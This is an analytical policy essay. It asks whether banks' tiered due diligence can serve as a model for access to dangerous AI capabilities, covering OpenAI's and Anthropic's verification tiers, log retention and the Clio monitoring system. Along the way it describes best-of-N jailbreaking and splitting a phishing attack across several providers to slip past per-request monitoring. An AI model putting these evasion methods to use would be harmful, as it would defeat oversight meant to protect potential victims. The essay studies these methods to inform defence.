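# Where financial due diligence breaks down as a model for access to AI capabilities

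## Tiered due diligence in finance and the case for copying it

Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime so that they appear to come from a lawful source. A drug dealer who takes in thousands of banknotes a week cannot easily buy a house with them, because the seller's lawyer or the bank will ask where they came from. But if the dealer owns a restaurant and mixes the notes with its takings, the dealer can deposit them as payment for meals. A few transfers between companies in different countries then make the money harder to trace to the crime, and it comes back as what looks like an ordinary loan or investment. Most of these steps need a bank account, so governments have made banks responsible for much of the policing.

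In customer due diligence, a bank identifies a customer, verifies their identity, learns what they want the account for, and then monitors the account. The identity and background checks are commonly called "know your customer", or KYC. By 2026 the leading AI companies were running similar schemes to decide who may use their models for work such as probing computer systems for weaknesses. Policy writers had also proposed KYC duties for AI users more widely and for firms that rent out computing power.

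### What the financial standard requires

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the world standard. It drew up its first forty Recommendations in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money, and later extended them to cover the proceeds of other crimes and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The current set is FATF (2012), which the body has amended several times, including in February 2025. Countries write the Recommendations into their own law, and FATF and its regional partners evaluate how well each has done so. FATF does not supervise banks itself.

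Recommendation 10 is the core of the scheme. Countries should forbid banks to keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names. Banks must carry out due diligence when they take on a customer or when someone without an account makes a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros. They must also do so for certain wire transfers, and whenever they suspect laundering or doubt identity data they collected earlier. The 15,000 threshold therefore matters only for one-off transactions, because opening an account or arousing suspicion triggers the checks at any amount.

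The due diligence itself consists of four measures:

1. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity from reliable, independent documents or data.
2. It identifies the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and takes reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. For a company, this includes understanding who owns and controls it.
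3. It establishes the purpose and intended nature of the relationship.
4. It keeps the relationship under review and checks that transactions fit what it knows about the customer, the customer's business and the risk, including, where necessary, the source of the funds.

A bank that cannot complete these measures must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and must consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

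All four measures apply to every customer, but their depth varies. Under what FATF calls the risk-based approach, customers get simplified due diligence where the risk is low, standard due diligence in most cases, and enhanced due diligence where the risk is high. Before February 2025, the FATF standard asked for measures "commensurate with" the risks and left countries free to permit simplified ones. Amendments that month required measures to be "proportionate" to the risks and said countries "should allow and encourage" simplified measures where they find lower risks. The change responded to a worry that cautious banks were applying heavy checks to nearly everyone and shutting out poor customers who had few documents and posed little danger. Copying the current financial model therefore means copying a duty to simplify checks for low-risk customers as well as a duty to be strict with others.

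Two further duties make the checks useful after the event. Recommendation 11 requires banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual transactions and, if necessary, to serve as evidence in a prosecution. Banks must also keep identity documents, account files and their own analyses for at least five years after the relationship ends. Under Recommendation 20, a bank that suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing must promptly report this to the country's financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives such reports. The law must forbid bank staff to reveal that they are filing the report, usually called a suspicious transaction report, and must protect them from liability if they report in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

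### Two customers

When a retired teacher opens a basic bank account to receive a pension and pay rent, the bank checks the teacher's identity card. The account isn't held through a company, so the customer is also the beneficial owner. The type of account makes its purpose clear, so the bank has little reason to ask more. FATF also lets countries allow a bank to finish verifying identity shortly after the account opens, if the bank controls the risk and the delay is essential to avoid interrupting normal business. Afterwards, the bank's software compares payments with those expected of a pensioner, and probably nobody looks at the account for years.

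A bank can apply lighter checks only while the customer's risk stays low. If 40,000 euros arrives from an unknown foreign company and leaves for a third country the next day, the payments no longer fit the customer's profile. Suspicion itself triggers due diligence, so the bank has to investigate and may have to file a report.

Now suppose that a deputy transport minister from another country wants an account in the name of a property company. The bank applies the four ordinary measures and discovers that the minister owns the company. FATF classes holders of prominent public office as "politically exposed persons" because their positions give them opportunities to take bribes, and it requires extra steps for foreign officeholders. The bank must have a system for detecting such customers, and a senior manager must approve the relationship. The bank must also take reasonable measures to establish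 the source of both the minister's overall wealth and the funds going into the account, and it must monitor the account more closely. The same rules cover family members and close associates, so registering the company to a brother would not avoid these steps.

Say the minister documents a salary and the sale of some family land, and the bank opens the account. Two years later a road-building contractor pays the property company a large consultancy fee. The bank compares the payment with its file, suspects a bribe and reports it without telling the minister. The state then takes over, and Recommendation 4 asks countries to give their authorities the power to suspend the transaction, freeze or seize the money, and eventually confiscate it.

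The minister ends up with much the same account as the teacher. Some banks cap the balance on their simplest accounts, but a higher tier in finance generally means more scrutiny for an ordinary service. AI companies use tiers somewhat differently, giving customers who pass heavier checks access to capabilities that other customers don't have.

### How AI companies tier access

Tiers are needed because some work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A security engineer who has repaired a flaw in a company's software may want a working attack on it to confirm that the repair holds. A criminal wants the same attack to use on companies that have not made the repair. The two requests can be worded identically, so a provider that judges only the wording must either refuse the engineer or help the criminal. The provider therefore has reason to ask who is making the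 request and why.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on May 7, describes three levels of access under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software, triaging vulnerabilities and checking that patches work. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems (penetration testing and red teaming). This level requires stronger verification and account controls, and OpenAI first opened it as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

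OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published software flaw. The default model declined to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered defensive help instead, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but declined to run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI said it had trained this preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels in May differed mainly in what they permitted. The safeguards still blocked verified defenders from activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

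OpenAI has since changed the programme, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), dated August 10, sets out two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for use in vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. Daybreak Red includes the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the new tiers seem to continue the May levels under other names. OpenAI controls admission through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, and from September 1 it required hardware security keys on individual accounts.

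The company also measured how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model of the time, completed 1.5% of them under ordinary access and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. This internal test uses the requests most likely to be refused, so it is weak evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue exists for. For the most dangerous requests, though, nearly all of the difference is between Blue and Red. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August model, to be better at some specialised tasks, including finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains, so it differed in ability as well as in what it was permitted to do.

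OpenAI released another model, GPT‑6 Cyber, on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its own risk framework, and initially admitted only a select group of approved Daybreak Red customers. By default, their API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the Red tier over the following weeks, and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. Riley also notes that Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

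Anthropic separates its customers in another way, by selling one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Customers have to apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A less capable model automatically answers many of the questions that Fable's safeguards flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In most applications, Claude Opus 4.8 receives the flagged cybersecurity questions and Claude Opus 5 receives the biology ones.

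Mythos and Fable both cost 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers measure use). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares them directly on one benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards stepped in. A customer therefore gains little by applying for Mythos for most work, and admission matters mainly in the two fields where Anthropic fears misuse.

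The cybersecurity programme has its own tiers. It had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now lists three, each of which includes Mythos.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
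| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also attest to background checks and controls on devices and networks, and provide proof of its standing, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application together with the US government. It forbids some uses in all tiers, including extortion and the mass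 destruction of data. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

Much of this resembles a bank's due diligence. OpenAI says that wider access depends on greater confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. These criteria are close to a bank's questions about identity and purpose. Both companies monitor use after admission, and Anthropic by default keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to do so. Another parallel is correspondent banking, in which one bank provides services to another. When the second bank's customers can directly use its account with the first, FATF requires the first bank to satisfy itself that the second has checked them. Anthropic is stricter about access for a security firm's clients. The firm needs separate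 approval to use the programme's models to serve them, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients prompt the model themselves.

### The argument in five premises

The financial model is attractive because it offers a middle course between withholding a dangerous ability from everyone and releasing it to everyone. It puts most of the burden on the few customers who want the riskiest services, and governments and banks have decades of practice with it. Advocates of copying it conclude that an AI provider should identify the customers who want dangerous capabilities, check them in proportion to the risk, monitor what they do, and refuse or cut off those who fail. But banks' procedures work, to the extent that they do, because of certain facts about money and the institutions that move it, so the case for copying them depends on AI capability being similar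 in five respects.

1. **The provider holds a record from which transfers can be reconstructed.** A bank's ledger shows the sender, the recipient, the amount and the date, and an investigator can match it with the ledger of the other bank. FATF also requires information about the sender and the recipient to stay with a wire transfer along the whole payment chain. For AI, the premise is that a provider's logs can do the same job.

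2. **Stopping, freezing or recovering what was transferred can limit the harm.** A bank can decline a payment, and a court can confiscate the balance years later. A late discovery is therefore still worth making. The corresponding claim about AI is that a provider or an authority can still contain a dangerous capability after a customer has obtained it.

3. **Risk rises with the amount, so thresholds can sort customers.** This is the reasoning behind the line at 15,000 dollars or euros for one-off transactions, and behind the separate thresholds for casinos and for cash sales of precious metals. An AI provider could sort its customers in the same way only if heavy use or high spending went along with danger.

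4. **A refused customer has no easy equivalent elsewhere.** More than 180 countries have endorsed the FATF standard, so the next bank should ask the same questions. FATF also wants countries to license or register money transfer businesses, and it extends due diligence to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and others through whom money might otherwise pass. A refusal by an AI company has comparable force if the customer cannot get nearly the same help from another model.

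5. **The provider can tie what was transferred to a named customer.** The ban on anonymous accounts serves this end, as do the rules on beneficial owners, which look for the person behind a company. Without a name, neither a suspicion report nor a prosecution gets very far. In the AI case the premise is that an investigator who finds a harmful output can trace it back to the model that produced it, the account that requested it and the person who used the account.

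## AI providers keep logs, but there is no ledger of transfers

The first premise is that an AI provider's logs can serve the same purposes as a bank's ledger. Investigators can use a ledger to reconstruct a payment long after it happened, match one bank's entry against another's, and add up the small payments someone made in place of a large one to avoid notice.

### What a ledger makes possible

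Reconstructing past payments depends on banks' duty under FATF's Recommendation 11 to keep records for five years. FATF also expects banks to answer the authorities' requests for those records swiftly. Suppose the bank had missed the contractor's fee to the deputy minister's property company, and the police took an interest only four years later. The bank could still produce the date, the amount and the accounts on both sides, because it keeps records of every payment, including those that looked innocent.

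Matching works because two institutions record the same event. The contractor's bank deducts the fee from one balance and the minister's bank adds it to another, so if somebody deletes or alters one entry, the other will reveal the change. Matching is harder when a payment passes through several banks, which is why Recommendation 16 requires the customers' details to travel with the payment.

In June 2025, FATF revised Recommendation 16 to set a standard list of details (name, address and date of birth) for cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros (FATF, 2025). It also clarified that the payment chain starts with the institution that takes the customer's instruction, so investigators know which firm to ask. Institutions will also have to use tools against fraud and error, such as verifying the recipient's bank details. Countries have until the end of 2030 to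 apply the changes, and FATF consulted on guidance in summer 2026 (FATF, 2026).

The financial system's records of transfers have gaps. Card purchases of goods and services are exempt from the full requirements. In the United States, financial institutions have to keep records of transfers and pass customer details along with them only when the amount is $3,000 or more. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that in November 2026 regulators abandoned plans to lower this threshold. Cash changes hands unrecorded until someone takes it to a bank.

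US law requires banks to add up a person's cash transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the country's financial intelligence unit, if they total more than $10,000 in a business day. If someone makes three cash deposits of $4,000 in one day, no single deposit passes the threshold, but the third brings the total to $12,000, and the bank must file a report.

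*§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000, even if it doesn't suspect a crime. The bank must count its domestic branches together and count weekend deposits towards the next business day. If it knows who is behind the deposits, a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting the money between branches or across a weekend and the following Monday.

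The reporting duty covers only what a single institution knows. FinCEN's 2003 ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* concerns a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to report them. Someone who deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three unconnected banks triggers no such report. But US law forbids splitting cash to avoid the report, regardless of the number of banks or days involved, and an investigator who obtains the three banks' records can add up the deposits.

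### What an AI provider's log contains

OpenAI tells developers that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as the outputs of classifiers (programs that here sort text to detect misuse). It keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps logs for its most capable models for at least 30 days. These logs are not all in one place, because when a customer uses a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

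FATF asks banks to keep records for five years, about sixty times as long as a 30-day retention period for AI conversations. Suppose a criminal gets help from a model in January and uses it in an attack in March. By the time investigators identify the account, the provider will probably have deleted the conversation, unless its own systems flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. The surviving logs are therefore mostly those that someone already had a reason to keep. A bank's old records are useful partly because they include payments that nobody questioned at the time.

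An AI provider's log records which account received the model's answer but not where the answer went next, and keeping the log for longer would not change that. The user may paste the text into an email, read it aloud to a friend or build it into a program, and no second institution records its arrival. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, extend the record a little, because the instructions they send to those tools are model output and so are logged too. But data sent to another company's service falls under that company's retention policy, as OpenAI warns its customers.

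The log also lacks a common unit for comparing transfers. Providers bill by the token, which measures only the length of a text. A few lines of working attack code can be more dangerous than a long history of computer crime, so a customer's token count is a very poor measure of what they have obtained.

Suppose someone wants to steal passwords from a company's staff. They ask one provider how a common login system resets forgotten passwords. They ask another to draft a friendly email from an IT department about an upgrade, and a third to write a web form that saves whatever visitors type into it. Each request is ordinary, and each provider would be right to help. No provider can see the other two requests, so none can tell that the three together make up most of a phishing attack.

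Three unconnected banks would not know about each other's deposits either. But an investigator who combined their records could add the deposits up to $12,000, whoever made them. The three answers can't be added up, and an IT manager preparing a real upgrade might ask for the same three things in one afternoon. To tell the manager from the thief, the investigator would need to know who asked and what they did next.

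Because money has a common unit, politicians can also argue about where to set a threshold. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the $10,000 figure raised to ease the burden on banks. AI answers have no comparable unit of danger, so someone would have to invent one before politicians could have the same argument.

### When the provider keeps no content

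Some business customers are approved for zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception, for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company must report by law. Customers want this arrangement because they handle health records, financial data or unpublished research, and may have promised their own clients that nobody else will store the data.

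Automated safeguards still check requests under zero data retention, but OpenAI's existing ones assess each interaction separately. While this is enough to block an obvious request for malware, it can't reveal that a harmless-looking request is the fourth step of a harmful task, because the provider has discarded the first three.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that this was too little for its strongest models and required 30 days' retention, even for organisations that had zero data retention for other models. One attack it cited as a reason was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each variation may look like a clumsy question, and the attack is obvious only when they are seen together. Anthropic made the same argument about espionage and data extortion campaigns.

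Enterprise customers objected. By September, Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still keeps the 30-day minimum as the default but offers eligible customers temporary zero data retention for their own internal applications. The offer lists the Fable models but not Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. It is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

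OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the systems detect a risk, OpenAI staff learn its category and severity but can't read the conversation. The customer can investigate and may choose to share the details.

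This restores some of the ability to see patterns without restoring the provider's record. It seems well suited to a hospital that wants to catch one employee misusing a model, because the hospital has good reason to cooperate. It is weaker when the customer is the suspect, because the customer holds the evidence. OpenAI has kept a stronger power for such cases. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can give a customer written notice, make a model ineligible for zero data retention for that customer, and then keep and read the conversations that its classifiers flag. A bank that files a suspicious transaction report, by contrast, must not tell the customer about it.

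OpenAI had already linked access to visibility in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on April 14, which introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a forerunner of the cybersecurity models described earlier. It warned that access to permissive and cyber-capable models might come with limitations, especially for "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. This applied particularly to customers who reach the models through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may know less about the user, their systems and the purpose of a request. The reasoning is close to that of Recommendation 10, although OpenAI said only that it may limit access, while a bank that can't complete its checks must refuse the business.

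With an open-weight model, no provider can impose such a condition, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission or knowledge. When someone runs the model on their own computer, the developer has no log, and any record is one the user chose to keep. Cash also moves without a ledger, but a criminal with a suitcase of banknotes usually wants to get them into a bank eventually, and the $10,000 report applies at that point. Text from a privately run model can be useful without ever passing through a provider.

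### What an AI provider can read

The comparison has favoured banks so far, but their records contain much less about a customer's purpose than an AI provider's do. A bank sees a name and an amount, and has to infer what a payment is for from the customer's file, the other party and perhaps a short reference from the payer. When the road-building contractor pays the minister's company for "consultancy", the bank can't tell from the transfer whether any consulting took place. An AI provider that keeps content has the whole request, often with the user's reasons, corrections and follow-up questions, and its systems can assess the request before the model answers.

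Software can look for patterns among conversations that are too numerous to read by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and sorts them into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can explore. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

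In ordinary research use, Clio hides individuals' identities by instructing the models to leave out private details and by discarding clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

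This has produced something much like adding up deposits. Clio found a large cluster of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that one operation was coordinating them to abuse the service, and removed them. In another case, many accounts were using the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play, and in a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to escape a simple search for repeated text, but Clio caught them because it compares meanings.

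Clio is good at finding many similar conversations, but the password thief's three requests are dissimilar. Even if all three went to one provider, a system that clusters by task would probably put them under login systems, office email and web development. The provider would do better to read the account's whole history, which is one reason to keep it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it may miss a plan spread across requests to different models. It also can't show what users did with the answers, and its safety runs exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

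Interpreting conversations also introduces errors that adding up transfers does not. The researchers used Clio to compare Anthropic's safety classifiers of the time with a separate model's judgement of how worrying each conversation was. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, but the classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions related to security or networking, as well as conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Newer classifiers are presumably better, but a provider still has to decide what a conversation means before acting on it, which is why Anthropic did not let Clio's clusters trigger penalties without human review.

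### Which functions carry over

Investigators can use AI logs to reconstruct past exchanges, within limits. A provider that keeps content can reproduce an exchange word for word, which gives an investigator more information than a payment record would. The limits are the 30-day retention period and the customers whose content the provider doesn't hold, and both are matters of policy. Providers already keep data for longer when the law requires it, so a legislature could impose a period closer to the five years required of banks. But companies would then have to store years of people's medical worries and business secrets, which is more intrusive than storing their payments. Such a law also wouldn't produce logs for an open-weight model that someone runs privately.

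Matching requires a second institution to record the arrival of what the first one sent. No institution does this for text that leaves an AI service, so keeping logs longer would not make matching possible. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a model's output, might sometimes show where a text came from, but they would not record who received it.

Providers can perform the third function, adding up, but they do it by judgement instead of arithmetic. Within one company's retained logs, this can work better than a bank's threshold because it can catch a coordinated operation in which no single request breaks a rule. A provider can't include activity at other companies unless providers share what they find. Even then, they would be sharing suspicions that another analyst might reasonably dispute, whereas three banks that compare their deposits will all get the same total of $12,000.

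## Money can be frozen or recovered, knowledge cannot

A record of a transfer is most useful while somebody can still freeze or recover the money. If the police discover after four years that the road-building contractor bribed the deputy minister, they can ask a court to take the money from the property company. The second premise is that an AI provider or the state can similarly limit the harm after a customer obtains something dangerous.

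### Taking back a bribe and taking back an answer

A freeze under FATF's Recommendation 4 temporarily stops an owner from selling or moving property during the case. Confiscation is permanent and follows a court's final decision, usually three to six years after the freeze, according to Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). The Recommendation also covers other property of the same value, so a minister who has spent a bribe by then may lose a house instead.

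Suppose a model has written working attack code for a criminal, who passes it to three accomplices. All four now have the whole code, whereas they would have had to divide a sum of money. The police might seize every laptop and still miss a copy on a memory stick, and if the dangerous part is a single idea, the criminals can remember it. The provider can close the account, but it can delete only the copy in its own log, which investigators need. Seizing other property in place of the code would not take the code away. Imprisoning one of the four does not make the code less useful to the other three.

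Stopping part of a flow also achieves less with knowledge than with money. If a bank blocks half of a million-euro transfer, the criminal has half a million euros less to spend and probably does less harm as a result. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), cites a model in which laundered money leads to further crime worth 6% to 10% of the original proceeds. In that model, halving the amount laundered would roughly halve the further crime.

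Unlike a sum of money, a single fact can't be divided, so one successful request reveals all of it, no matter how many earlier requests a safeguard blocked. Suppose a safeguard blocks half of all requests for a dangerous fact, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times has only about a one in a thousand chance of being blocked every time (0.5¹⁰). A safeguard that blocks 99% of requests is far better against a single attempt, but someone who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

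Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones, and a provider that notices a string of refused requests can close the account before the hundredth attempt. The calculation therefore exaggerates the danger from one persistent user whom the provider is watching. It is more accurate for several people who don't appear to be connected, because each starts with no history of refused requests and any of them can pass the answer to the rest. In both cases, the share of requests blocked is a poor measure of protection, because the number of tries attackers get before someone stops them matters more.

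Some leaked knowledge can lose its value. Code that exploits a software flaw stops working on a computer once the owner installs a patch. Patching is probably the closest equivalent to confiscation for AI output, and it makes even late discovery of misuse worthwhile in cybersecurity. A provider that learns its model helped someone exploit an unknown flaw can warn the software's maker. But this remedy depends on people outside the AI company, and many owners install patches late or never. Biology has no equally quick remedy. A vaccine or drug may eventually reduce the harm a particular pathogen can do, but a method for producing that pathogen will work as well in ten years as it does today.

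### How much money finance gets back

Authorities can recover criminal money, but they recover only a small part of what criminals earn. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that authorities seized about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system, and Europol estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the effect of anti-money laundering policy at less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Each estimate divides the money recovered by a much less certain figure for what criminals made or laundered.

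| Estimate | Money recovered | Compared with | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pietschmann and Walker | $3.1 billion seized in 38 countries, in 2010 or the latest year available | $1.6 trillion available for laundering worldwide in 2009 | 0.2% |
| Europol | €1.2 billion confiscated a year in the EU, 2010–2014 | €110 billion a year from illicit markets in the EU | 1.1% |
| Pol | About $3 billion a year | About $3 trillion in criminal funds a year | 0.1% or less |

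For the UN figure, Pietschmann and Walker pooled earlier studies and estimated criminal proceeds of $2.1 trillion for 2009, of which $1.6 trillion (plausible range $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion) was available for laundering. The seizure data came from the US State Department, which covered 62 countries and obtained figures for 38. More than 80% of the money was seized in North America, which may partly reflect energetic American prosecutors and partly other countries' failure to report. Seizures missing from the data count as zero, while the laundering estimate covers the whole world, so the true share seized could be somewhat higher than 0.2%.

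Europol asked the asset recovery offices of the EU's 28 member states for figures on frozen and confiscated property, and 25 states replied. Twenty-one offices supplied amounts for frozen property, but only 15 could do so for confiscated property, because many never learn what the courts finally decided. Frozen property averaged €96.3 million per country per year, or 0.018% of the responding countries' average GDP. Europol applied that percentage to the whole EU and estimated that €2.4 billion was frozen each year, or 2.2% of the €110 billion that an earlier research project had estimated for illicit markets. The same method gave 1.1% for confiscated property.

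The average leaves out the highest and lowest responses in each year, which is a common way to stop outliers from distorting a result. The highest response ranged from €4.4 billion in 2013 to €9.1 billion in 2010, so in every year a single respondent reported freezing more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. If those amounts were right, the EU was freezing at least 4% of the €110 billion, and more than 8% in 2010. They may not be comparable with the other responses, because offices valued land and companies by different rules. But excluding the highest response changes the result by more than the difference between most of the published estimates.

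Europol acknowledged these weaknesses. It called its own figures conservative and described many estimates of criminal profits as "mythical numbers", a borrowed phrase for numbers whose data and methods are unclear. These caveats tend to disappear when others repeat the result. The European Commission used the figures in a 2020 report, and *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020), which summarizes that report, states without caveats that about 2% of criminal proceeds in the EU are frozen and 1% confiscated.

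Pol's calculation, the simplest of the three, compares about $3 billion recovered with $3 trillion in criminal proceeds. The passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), adds that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol also warned that the data were "poorly validated" and that the findings could not be definitive. The argument doesn't depend on precise data, though, because criminals would still keep 99% of their money even if the true recovery rate were ten times higher.

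Researchers disagree about why recovery is so low. Pietschmann and Walker compared it with drug seizures, in which authorities intercepted more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine. They asked whether launderers were so much cleverer than traffickers, and concluded that the rules were adequate but that some countries applied them badly. Pol thinks that blaming poor implementation is a convenient excuse and that the design may be at fault. The dispute matters because an AI company that copied the scheme could hope to implement it better, but would also copy any flaw in its design.

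Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* that no credible estimate exists of the total amount laundered, globally or nationally, or of most of the serious harms that the anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing (AML/CTF) system is meant to avert. Without a credible total, nobody can calculate what share the authorities catch or tell whether laundering has fallen. This objection applies as much to the system's defenders as to its critics, because a bank regulator who says that due diligence works has no better estimate of the total than Pol does.

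Officials disagree about the goal of anti-money laundering policy. When policymakers and prosecutors around the EU were asked what it was, some said reducing laundering, while others said reducing crime in general, confiscating criminals' assets, fighting tax evasion or complying with the FATF Recommendations (Ferwerda 2018, *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*). A country could comply with the Recommendations without making progress on any of the other goals. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that effectiveness is hard to measure, but after trying several approaches they still find the American-led regime expensive and apparently far from effective.

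Recovery rates don't count the launderer whom a bank turned away, the one who never tried, or the gang that the police broke up after following a suspicious payment. Pietschmann and Walker describe following money to the underlying crime as the main reason for having anti-money-laundering laws. These omissions matter for AI because a provider can't recover an answer at all, so its version of due diligence would have to work entirely through prevention and investigation. There are hardly any figures on either in the financial system.

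### Accepting misses when the harm is rare and very large

Governments tolerate a system that recovers so little partly because laundering involves many transactions, most of which do limited damage individually. Each sum recovered is a gain, and a bank that misses one suspicious transfer can learn from the next. Some of the most feared harms from dangerous AI capabilities would be rare and enormous, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a power grid.

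Suppose that 20 people a year want a model's help to cause a disaster, and that each of them could do it with that help. Due diligence that stopped 95% of them would outperform any estimate of what finance achieves, but it would still let one person through each year. These numbers are invented, and very few people both want to cause a disaster and are capable of it. Still, the example shows why a success rate that is excellent for stopping money laundering may be inadequate for preventing disasters.

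The rarity of disasters also makes it hard to learn whether the checks work. A year without one could mean that a provider's safeguards stopped every attacker or that no one attacked. Banks see enough fraud and laundering to compare screening methods. An AI provider can get some of this experience by hiring people to test its safeguards, but it can't easily test whether it is right about which customers are dangerous.

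Even imperfect due diligence can be worth a lot of effort for a capability that is already widely available. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A check that lowers that chance by a tenth saves 100 lives a year on average, which few safety measures match.

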